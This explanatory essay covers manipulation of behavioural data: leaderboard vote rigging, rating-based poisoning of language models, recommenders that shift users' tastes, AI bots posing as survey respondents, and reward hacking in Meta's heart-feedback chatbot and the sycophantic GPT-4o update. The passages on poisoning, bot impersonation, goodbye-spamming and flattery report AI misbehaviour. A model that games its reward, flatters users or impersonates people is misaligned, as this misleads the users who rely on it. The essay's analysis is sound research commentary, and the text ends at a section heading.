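Manipulation is easier to study in public rankings of chatbots, because researchers can take the real votes, add dishonest ones and recalculate. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user types a question, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model:

**probability that A beats B = *eᵃ* / (*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*)**

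Here *a* and *b* are the two models' scores, and the site picks the scores that best fit all the votes. A model's rank depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own, so a vote between two other models can change it.

The site hides the models' names so that people can't simply vote for their favourite. But in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and several universities could tell whether a reply came from a chosen model more than 95% of the time. They then added simulated dishonest votes to about 1.7 million real ones. Moving the fifth-placed model to fourth took 322 votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. A manipulator would have to go through about 206,000 comparisons to cast 3,127 votes, because the chosen model appears in so few.

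Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, raised a chosen model's ranking more efficiently by also rigging votes between other models. With 20,000 rigged votes, just over 1% of the total, the chosen model rose about ten places on average, compared with four when they rigged only the votes on that model. These figures assume that the manipulator always knows which models are competing. In a more realistic simulation, the average gain was three to five places.

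*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Many models could rise two or three places if fewer than 2% of the votes were dishonest. The largest rise was 20 places, with up to about 10% of the votes dishonest. The number of dishonest votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

Fleisig and colleagues also found that someone can raise a model's ranking without any dishonest votes by flooding the site with questions that suit it. This deliberately creates selection error, because each vote is sincere but the questions no longer represent what people usually ask. It raised some models by 15 places, and entering extra copies of certain rival models had a similar maximum effect. Together, the two methods raised one model by 45 places, though only nine of the 55 models rose by more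 than ten.

Rankings can be fragile even when nobody cheats. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. The top two were versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores, so the swap hardly matters. Removing 17 of nearly 110,000 basketball games also changed the top-rated team. A ranking based on expert judges and 80 carefully written questions was much sturdier, and its top model changed only after 92 of 3,355 votes were removed. Readers can sensibly ignore small gaps between neighbours in any such ranking, but a rise of 15 places would mislead even a cautious reader.

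All of these results come from simulations with past votes. The operators of Chatbot Arena said in early 2025 that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the real ranking.

### What the defences cost

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attack on the site would cost about $440 if it had no defences. The site has always had some protection and has been adding more. The researchers accept that nobody can stop a manipulator with enough money to hire real people, so they aim to make cheating expensive. The last two defences in the table come from Min and colleagues and from Fleisig and colleagues.

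| Defence | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring a login | Makes each fake voter more expensive | People may use the site differently when they aren't anonymous |
| Limiting votes per account | Forces manipulators to open more accounts | Turns away keen, honest users |
| A puzzle to solve before each vote | Adds a small charge to every fake vote | Takes up honest users' time |
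| Flagging unusual voting patterns | Catches careless manipulators | Misses those who copy the public ranking in their other votes |
| Publishing slightly wrong scores | Catches manipulators who copy the ranking | Makes the ranking less accurate for everyone |
| Discarding surprising results | Cuts a rise of about ten places to six or seven | Throws away honest votes for weaker models |
| Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models | Cuts the largest gain from extra copies from 15 places to eight | Slightly increases the average gain |

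For anyone measuring values, flagging unusual voters and discarding surprising votes have the most worrying drawbacks. People with minority tastes vote in unusual ways, and a filter can't easily distinguish them from cheats.

### When one user's ratings reach everyone

Rigged votes change only how models are ranked, but dishonest ratings can change a model itself if its developer trains it on users' ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user who can only type prompts and rate the replies could change what a model tells everyone else. They used small, freely available models and, in the main tests, trained them on 2,000 ratings, 10% of which were malicious.

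The share of multiple-choice answers in which the model accepted a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to 81%. The model included a security flaw in 60% of its coding solutions. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so routine testing would probably miss the damage.

Honest ratings diluted the malicious ones less than we might expect. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. In a simple average of yes-or-no answers, 1% fake answers could move the result by at most one percentage point. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the malicious ratings all push in one direction, while the honest ones are mostly about other things. Honest ratings of recipes, for example, don't counteract a false story about share prices.

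The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when 40% of the ratings were malicious. With 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it gave false answers 16% of the time. A second training method also produced much smaller effects. It seems easier to push a model towards something it already does, such as writing careless code, than to teach it a new falsehood. Moral and political leanings may also be easier to shift, because a model can already argue for either side, but Hillel and colleagues didn't test this.

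A developer could limit how much any one account contributes to training, or inspect clusters of ratings on the same unusual subject. But a cluster may also come from a small group with a genuine complaint, such as patients with a rare disease who keep getting wrong information from the chatbot.

### Likes that follow other likes

People can distort each other's traces without meaning to. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor studied a news website where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote. The first person to see a comment with an added upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Because the upvotes were assigned at random, the quality of the comments can't explain the difference.

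The false downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them. The effects of herding therefore didn't cancel out over many comments, and scores were too high wherever the early votes were positive. Herding was clear for politics but not for general news, so an analyst comparing interest in the two would have mistaken some of the herding for greater interest in politics.

A thousand likes would be a thousand pieces of evidence only if people had reached their opinions separately. If seeing the same early votes makes any two people's ratings correlate by *r*, then *n* ratings contain as much information as this many independent ones:

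***n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)**

With *r* at 0.05, a thousand likes are equivalent to about 20 independent judgements, and so are a million, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*r*.

A site can reduce herding by hiding the count until a person has voted, but then readers can't use it to decide what to read. Herding also makes fake accounts more effective, because a few early fake likes can attract real ones, which remain after the site deletes the fake accounts.

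### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tended to break down once the authorities used them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put this more generally: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A measure usually tracks a goal only as long as people raise their scores in the usual ways. Exam results are a fair guide to how much pupils have learned if schools improve them by teaching well. If funding depends on the results, some schools will drill pupils on past papers, and results will rise faster than learning. Similarly, most people get likes by writing something others enjoy, but once likes determine who gets an audience, people have a reason to buy them.

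Behavioural data can become misleading without anyone being dishonest. A company can accidentally distort its own measure, as Google did when it changed its search suggestions. Software that optimises a metric will also find methods its designers never considered, such as flattery in the case of chatbots. A recommender can raise engagement by changing what its users like.

### How a recommender can gain by changing its users

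Mina, a hypothetical user, likes many kinds of videos. Each week an app shows her ten. If they are a mixture, she clicks on five. If they are all angry political arguments, she clicks on only three, but after a week of watching them she develops a taste for them. From then on, she clicks on nine out of ten arguments, but only two out of ten videos from a mixture.

| What the app shows | Clicks in week 1 | Clicks in week 2 | Total |
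|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, then mixture | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Mixture, then arguments | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Arguments, then mixture | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Arguments, then arguments | 3 | 9 | 12 |

An app that maximises this week's clicks starts with the mixture. An app that maximises total clicks starts with arguments, because it loses two clicks in the first week but gains four in the second. It can adopt this strategy without any representation of manipulation, as long as it finds in its records that people who see arguments early click more later. Mina has become easier to predict, so the app's guesses are now right nine times in ten instead of five in ten.

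*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated users to test whether recommenders change people's tastes. The researchers represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. Users chose less randomly when their tastes lay in certain directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting tastes that way. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained to maximise long-term engagement. They also trained a third, which they penalised for moving users too far from their original tastes or from the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

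| Recommender | Value by users' current tastes | Value by their original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender did best on engagement (the first column), the only one of these measures a platform normally sees. Judged by users' original tastes, however, what they ended up watching had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender also shifted people's tastes, but less. Adding the penalty lowered engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising revenue may not.

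A real platform can't observe its users' tastes, so the researchers also estimated them from click records. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the harmful one, scoring it 1.28 by users' original tastes instead of −0.08. An internal audit using this method could therefore identify the worst system but understate how bad it was.

The researchers designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would improve the recommender's performance. The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to change tastes under these conditions, but not how often these conditions occur on real platforms.

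### Evidence from real feeds

Real feeds can change people's attitudes, as Piccardi and colleagues showed in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign and re-ranked their feeds for ten days. Some participants in one experiment saw fewer posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, while some in another experiment saw more of them.

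Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer than a control group, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. The researchers calculate that these shifts, produced by ten days of reordering posts, equal three years or more of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

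The experiment measured attitudes to a party, which can change faster than values. The researchers also chose the rankings themselves, so it doesn't show a company's system learning to change people because this increases engagement. Evidence of that still comes only from simulations. But Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people more political hostility, so a platform could easily make its users feel colder towards their opponents without intending to. An analyst who then inferred those feelings from posts on the platform would partly be measuring the effect of its ranking.

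### Which preferences should count?

Suppose Mina says, after two weeks of arguments, that she is glad the app introduced her to them. Two weeks of the mixture are worth 10 clicks by her original tastes and 4 by her new ones. Two weeks of arguments are worth 6 by her original tastes and 18 by her new ones. More data won't settle which figures to use, because the data are already complete.

The mathematics won't settle it either, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, because a different story can reverse our judgement even when every number stays the same. If the app had shown Mina chess lessons, which she found dull at first and then loved, most of us would think it had done her a favour.

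Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose preferences count, and find a serious flaw in each. Judging each moment by the person's tastes at that moment, as optimising for engagement does, rewards a system for changing people. Judging everything by the person's original tastes can keep the person stuck with them. In the paper's example, a therapy chatbot learns what a man wants at the outset and keeps encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question. Other rules are so restrictive that the system should often do nothing.

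They remain fairly optimistic, because people help friends through changes in taste without having a theory of how to do it. That's true, but a friend doesn't usually make money from the change or cause it in millions of people at once. Asking Mina beforehand whether she wants the app to broaden or change her tastes would help, because it would distinguish a chess course she signed up for from arguments she never requested. But she can't fully know in advance what it will be like to want something else.

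### Are surveys harder to manipulate?

A survey is hard to manipulate if the researchers choose who takes part. Pew invites people at random, so a manipulator with a thousand fake identities can't make it invite any of them. Face-to-face interviews are even harder to manipulate. The many cheaper online surveys that pay whoever signs up are vulnerable.

In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that answers questionnaires while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of the standard checks for bots and careless respondents. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 election. So few were needed partly because the race was close, just as two votes could change which chatbot ranked first because the top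 two were nearly tied. Shifting an estimate by ten points would take many more.

Real respondents use AI too. Zhang, Xu and Alvero, in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2024), found that about a third of participants on one online platform said they had used it to help answer open-ended questions. This weakens the case for asking open questions about values, because the answers may now be in a chatbot's words. Even someone Pew invited at random could have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, but each invitation can produce only one false response.

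Even careful recruitment does not protect against a system that has already changed people's minds. Participants in the experiment on X reported their colder feelings in a survey, and as far as anyone knows they were sincere.

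## Does training a language model on advertising data make it reflect public opinion?

Platforms already record which groups of people see which adverts. In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained language models on these records and report that the models' answers moved closer to those Americans give in surveys. If the adverts caused the improvement, developers could use this constantly updated data to make a model reflect a population's opinions, and perhaps its values, at low cost.

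The team, most of whom work at Adobe, collected 1,474,367 American ads by 122,636 advertisers from Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of ads on Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other platforms. The library lists each ad's content, dates and approximate cost, and breaks down its impressions (appearances on a screen) by state, age and gender.

Big groups get more impressions simply because they are big, so the researchers adjusted the figures using the 2020 census. In effect, they calculated:

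**apparent interest = group's share of impressions / group's share of the population**

California received 16% of the impressions for one Adobe ad but has about 12% of the population, so its share of impressions is only about 1.3 times its share of the population. After this adjustment for population, smaller states such as Utah and Oregon rose in the ranking. But the census also counts people who don't use Facebook, and a group that spends more time on Facebook will look more interested in almost everything.

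### Four training tasks

The researchers turned the ads into over 50 million training examples. The counts below come from *Align Via Actions*, a 2024 version of the same study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad generation | Keywords, advertiser, dates, budget and target group | The ad | 4.1 million |
| Audience prediction | An ad | The group that saw it most, or its budget or reach | 5.0 million |
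| Transcreation | An ad that did well with one group | A similar ad that did well with another | 20.2 million |
| "Transsuasion" | An ad with a low budget or few views | A similar ad with a bigger budget or more views | 29.2 million |

Half the examples therefore teach the model to write more persuasive ads, and some have little to do with opinions. In one, the model has to improve a DoorDash ad for people aged 25 to 34. The original promises to donate meals in Miami when people order from Sushi Maki. The "better" ad makes the same promise in San Francisco for orders from a restaurant called Saucy Asian. It's hard to see what this could teach a model about young people's opinions.

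### Similar ads, similar opinions

Before training the models, the researchers checked whether groups with similar advertising records also gave similar answers in Pew surveys. They scored every pair of groups on both kinds of similarity and correlated the scores. The correlation was 0.87 across pairs of regions and 0.65 across pairs of age and gender groups.

The first figure, 0.87, may rest on only six pairs of regions, because *Align Via Actions* shows Pew opinions for only four regions. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.99. The second test is easy to pass, because people in neighbouring age groups resemble each other in most ways. Data with no obvious link to opinion, such as spectacle prescriptions, might pass it too. As with the cultural distances from Facebook interests, similarity between groups doesn't show what either group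 thinks, and applying it to individuals would risk the ecological fallacy.

### What the score measures

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the original benchmark, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew surveys. Bhattacharyya and colleagues enlarged it to 14,554 questions and called the result OpinionQA-XL. Both compare the probability a model gives to each answer with the share of people who chose it:

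**score = 100 × (1 − distance / (*N* − 1)), averaged over all questions**

*N* is the number of possible answers. The distance is how many steps along the scale people's answers would have to move, on average, to match the model's. "Representativeness" compares the model's default answers with the whole public's. "Steerability" compares the model's answers with a particular group's, after it is prompted to answer as a member of that group.

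Suppose 40% of the public answer "very likely" to a question, 30% "somewhat likely", 20% "not very likely" and 10% "very unlikely".

| Model's probabilities for the four answers | Score |
|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% (a perfect match) | 100 |
| 25% each | 83 |
| 100% on "very likely", the most popular answer | 67 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% (the public's opinions reversed) | 67 |

A model can score in the eighties here by treating all the answers as equally likely, so such a score is less impressive than it sounds. An overconfident model can also raise its score by spreading its probabilities more evenly, without gaining any information about the public.

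### How much the scores rose

The researchers trained three sizes of Llama 2 and one of Llama 3, open models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. The figures below come from the tables in *ALPHA*, because its text gives different numbers in places (such as a 2.25-point gain for the smallest model). The figures show representativeness on OpinionQA-XL, then the gain on surveys from March to August 2023, after the base models' training data ended.

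| Model | Base chat model | After training on ads | Gain | Gain on later surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 83.61 | 85.15 | 1.54 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 83.93 | 85.16 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 81.18 | 85.76 | 4.58 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 85.08 | 86.65 | 1.57 | 0.24 |

On a question with four answers, a gain of 1.54 points equals moving about 4.6% of respondents by one step, such as from "very likely" to "somewhat likely". For the smallest and largest models, training closed about a tenth of the gap between the base model's score and a perfect score. The 13B model gained the most, but it started well behind the smaller ones.

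How researchers question a model can matter far more than training it on advertising data. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o mini on 84 political questions for 20 groups of Americans. When they asked it to estimate the percentage of a group choosing each answer, instead of asking it 20 times to answer as a member, the average distance between its answers and the group's fell by 0.107. That is an improvement of nearly 11 points on the 100-point scale, without any training.

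### Who gets to see an ad

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe their data as engagement and mention likes, shares and comments. But the breakdown by state, age and gender counts people who saw an ad, regardless of whether they liked it.

Who sees an ad depends first on the advertiser. If a burger chain with branches only in Utah advertises only there, Utah gets all the impressions but has only about 1% of the US population. The census adjustment then makes people in Utah look 100 times as interested as the average American. *Facebook Political Ads And Accountability* (2020) notes that the library doesn't reveal the targeting criteria for individual ads, so researchers can't correct for them.

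Meta then decides who in the target audience will see the ad. It holds an auction for each space on a user's screen, and an ad it considers relevant to the user can beat a higher bid. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought Facebook ads with identical targeting and varied one thing at a time:

- **Budget.** The same ad reached an audience that was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one.
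- **Content.** Some bodybuilding ads reached an audience that was over 80% male, and some cosmetics ads one that was over 90% female.
- **Invisible pictures.** The researchers made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. The audiences still differed depending on the hidden picture. Viewers' reactions can't explain this, so Facebook's software must have been predicting who would be interested.

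The budget result is a particular problem for ALPHA, because the same ad could count as evidence of men's or women's tastes depending on how much the advertiser spent.

The effect also applies to politics. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found that, with identical targeting, registered Democrats made up over 65% of the audience for Democratic campaign ads, under 40% for Republican ads and 47% for neutral ads. Showing a Bernie Sanders ad to conservatives cost $15.39 per thousand impressions, compared with $10.98 for a Donald Trump ad.

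In ALPHA's defence, Meta uses people's reactions to earlier ads to make its predictions, so a skewed audience is some evidence of what a group likes. Democrats, for example, probably prefer Democratic ads. But a model trained on these records learns Meta's guesses about people, including any stereotypes, mixed with advertisers' guesses and the effects of their budgets.

Newer work suggests that ad delivery is still skewed. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examines a state government's Google ads for small business owners. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but in 2024 the ads consistently reached more users whom Google had labelled male. Competition is one cause of such skews, because a group costs more to reach when many other advertisers want to reach it.

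Meta introduced a system in 2024 to reduce skew in housing, job and credit ads. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the system brings the mix of people who see an ad closer to the mix eligible to see it. That is fairer, but it would make the records less useful for inferring opinions. If the system worked perfectly, the gender breakdown would reflect only whom the advertiser targeted and who uses the platform.

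### What the models learned

If the scores rose because the models had learned what different groups like, the trained models should be good at predicting an ad's audience. *Align Via Actions* reports how often the three Llama 2 models predicted the audience correctly. The chat models were given five examples.

| Audience to predict | Random guessing | Chat models before training | After training on ads |
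|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 45–57% | 59–63% |
| Age group | 14% | 19–22% | 23–24% |
| State | 2% | 9–11% | 6–8% |

Training helped a little with gender and age, but it made the models worse at predicting the state.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also trained models with one region's ads left out. Without ads from the West, the score for Western opinions fell by 4.6 points, but the scores for the Northeast and the Midwest each fell by 4.5 and the South's fell by 4.9. They think ads from similar regions can substitute for one another. But if the Western ads had mainly taught the model what Westerners think, the West's score should have fallen the most.

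The 13B model also made about four-fifths of its gain on OpinionQA-XL with roughly a thousandth of the dataset, reaching 84.82 after training on 50,000 transsuasion examples. This is easier to explain if a short period of training changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions than if the model was gradually learning public opinion from millions of ads.

*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, by Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, makes this explanation more plausible. It found that models contain much more information about public opinion than appears in their answers. Extracting this information directly improved the match with human answers by 52–66%, which was competitive with fine-tuning.

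Besides the ads, Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained on conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and on a separate dataset of online behaviour. They don't report a model trained on these additions alone, so the comparison with the base chat models can't isolate the effect of the ads.

### New topics and later dates

The researchers' best reply is that the improvement extends beyond the training data. Only 28.25% of the topics in OpinionQA-XL overlap with those in the ads, yet the 13B model did well on subjects such as religion and online dating. All four models also improved on the 2023 surveys, whose results the base models couldn't have memorised.

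This is good evidence against memorisation, but weaker evidence that the ads carried information about opinions, because the models would also improve on unrelated topics if training had simply made them less overconfident. Most opinions change little within a few months, and the untrained 70B model scored almost as well on the later surveys (84.92) as on the whole benchmark (85.08). The researchers held back only ads published after June 2023, so the training data may include ads from the same months as some of the surveys.

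Another of their tests makes the ads seem an even less likely cause. They prompted the models to answer General Social Survey questions as people from particular years between 1972 and 2018. The 70B model's score rose from 77.18 to 81.30, its largest gain on any of the opinion tests. Facebook's ad archive goes back only to 2018, so its ads can hardly have taught the model what Americans thought decades earlier.

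### Training on survey answers instead

A developer who wants a model to match survey answers could train it on survey answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025), using about 70,000 examples, each giving one group of Americans' answers to one question. They tested the models on Pew surveys they had left out of training and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average distance from people's answers, so lower is better.

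| | Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on survey answers | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Another sample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before training, the model did barely better than a baseline that gave every answer the same probability. Training closed nearly half the gap between the model and a fresh sample of people, including on the survey from another organisation.

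The closest comparable figure for ALPHA is steerability on the original OpinionQA, where the 7B model's score rose from 79.18 to 81.98. If both studies scaled the distance in the same way, as the size of the figures suggests, training on survey data raised the score by 6.7 points and training on ads raised it by 2.8. The comparison is rough because the studies used different versions of Llama 2 and different sets of groups.

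Bhattacharyya and colleagues say their models outperform those trained on carefully curated opinion data. But the specially trained comparison models in their results table learned from CultureBank, a collection of cultural descriptions from TikTok and Reddit, not from survey answers.

Like other behavioural traces, ads are still cheaper and faster to collect than surveys. But the researchers needed Pew's surveys to test their method, and anyone who updated the model with new ads would need new surveys to check it.

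### A comparison that would decide the matter

Someone could test whether the ads carry useful information about opinions by training several copies of one current model for the same length of time:

1. A copy trained only on the added conversations and behaviour data.
2. A copy trained on the same data plus the ads, with the audiences shuffled at random between ads.
3. A copy trained on the same data plus the ads with their real audiences.
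4. A copy trained on survey answers.

All four copies would then predict the results of surveys conducted after the training data ended, each asked in whichever way works best for it. If the third did no better than the second, the information about who saw each ad would have added nothing. The scoring should also test differences between groups, such as whether the old or the young are more worried about crime, because a model can get a high average score by predicting nearly the same answers for every group.

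Even if the third copy performed best, it could have learned advertisers' targeting instead of people's preferences. To separate the two, researchers could record who clicked after buying an equal number of impressions for each group, much as Corpus and Koenecke did for men and women by splitting the agency's budget. Clicks have their own problems, but they record people's behaviour.

The evaluation should also test whether the copies act on the opinions they predict. A model might correctly estimate that 70% of people put privacy before convenience, then recommend the app that collects the most data. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tests for this kind of mismatch by comparing the values models state with the actions they choose. ALPHA's opinion benchmarks contain only multiple-choice questions, so its scores can't show whether training on ads changes what a model does for its users.

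## What happens when a chatbot is rewarded for its users' reactions?

Companies that run chatbots have a more direct source of information than advertising records, because users react to the chatbot's replies. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a heart, keep talking or leave. A developer can use these reactions to build a reward model for the chatbot.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried this with the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose hearts because they are clearly positive, Meta has enough users to collect a lot of them, and people who give more hearts are more likely to come back.

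The evidence on retention compares new users' behaviour on their first day with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later. A ten-percentage-point increase in a user's rate of giving hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, after controlling for how much they had used the chatbot that day. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. These effects are small, since if 30% of users normally return, 8% higher odds would make it 31.6%, and a ten-point increase is about a hundred times the average rate of hearts. People who already like chatbots probably give more hearts and return more often, so the link doesn't show that a chatbot that earns more hearts will keep more of its users.

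The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers collected a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They made sure that 100,000 of the replies had hearts, so that the reward model had enough to learn from.
2. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the right one higher about 85% of the time.
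3. They checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how much each version had changed the rate of hearts in live tests.
4. They trained three copies of a Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as scored by reward models that had learned from paid annotators. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.
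5. They randomly assigned Meta AI's users to one of the three copies, and each copy answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

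Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

The helpfulness scores have no natural zero, so the gap between them is easier to interpret. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula in the usual way, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply to the most heart-seeking one's about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not drastic loss of helpfulness.

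Han and colleagues found that the chatbot had mainly become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Its replies were about as long as before, but both copies trained for hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. For example, when a user says they are having a bad day, the original asks what is on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply offers reassurance and a list of places to get help instead. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

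### Why the goodbyes are reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured score in a way that doesn't serve its purpose. Meta wanted hearts because they suggested that a reply had pleased someone. But people often give a heart at the end of a chat that went well, when the chatbot says goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The good conversation had led to both the goodbye and the heart, but the reward model learned only that goodbyes and hearts went together. The chatbot then learned to say goodbye, which it could do without a good conversation first.

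In one case, a user typed gibberish several times, and the chatbot with the largest weight on hearts answered every message with another goodbye. This helps neither the user nor Meta, which presumably wants people to stay.

The reward model had passed a demanding check, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier chatbots. But nobody had trained those chatbots to earn hearts, so their training hadn't encouraged them to say goodbye at the wrong moment. The check showed that the reward model could predict hearts for ordinary chatbots, but training with that model produced a chatbot that behaved differently from them, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

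The needless goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts, however. They added about two percentage points to the share of replies containing "bye". Even if these replies were twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2%, not 28%. Most of the increase presumably came from the warmer tone. Whether that is also reward hacking depends on what the hearts were for. The warmer tone is a success if Meta wanted people to enjoy chatting, but if it wanted hearts to show that people were getting good help, the lower helpfulness score suggests that hearts had stopped showing this. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so a chatbot could earn a high score for a reply that was cheerful but wrong.

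Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only with the larger weight. With the smaller weight, they saw no repeated goodbyes, but the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. They suggest counting the prediction of hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only when the user was leaving.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

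OpenAI had a more serious problem with users' reactions in April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

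OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This can happen even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.7. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest reply. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the weight and the main signal 70%, the honest reply scores 0.54 and the flattering one 0.56, so training favours the flattering reply.

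Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

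The test on users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people rate flattery highly, they will do so both in the training data and in the test. The testers' doubts were valuable because they didn't come from those ratings.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a model over concerns about its behaviour even when tests on users looked good.

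The episode doesn't prove that thumbs ratings made the model sycophantic. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, among other things. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial by itself, but the combination may have caused the problem. It thinks the ratings probably made things worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put more of the blame on "short-term feedback". It also said there that it was already using thumbs ratings to shape its models, so the ratings alone don't necessarily produce this much flattery. Meta's experiment is better evidence about cause and effect, because its three chatbots differed only in the weight given to hearts.

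### What Claude's users approved of

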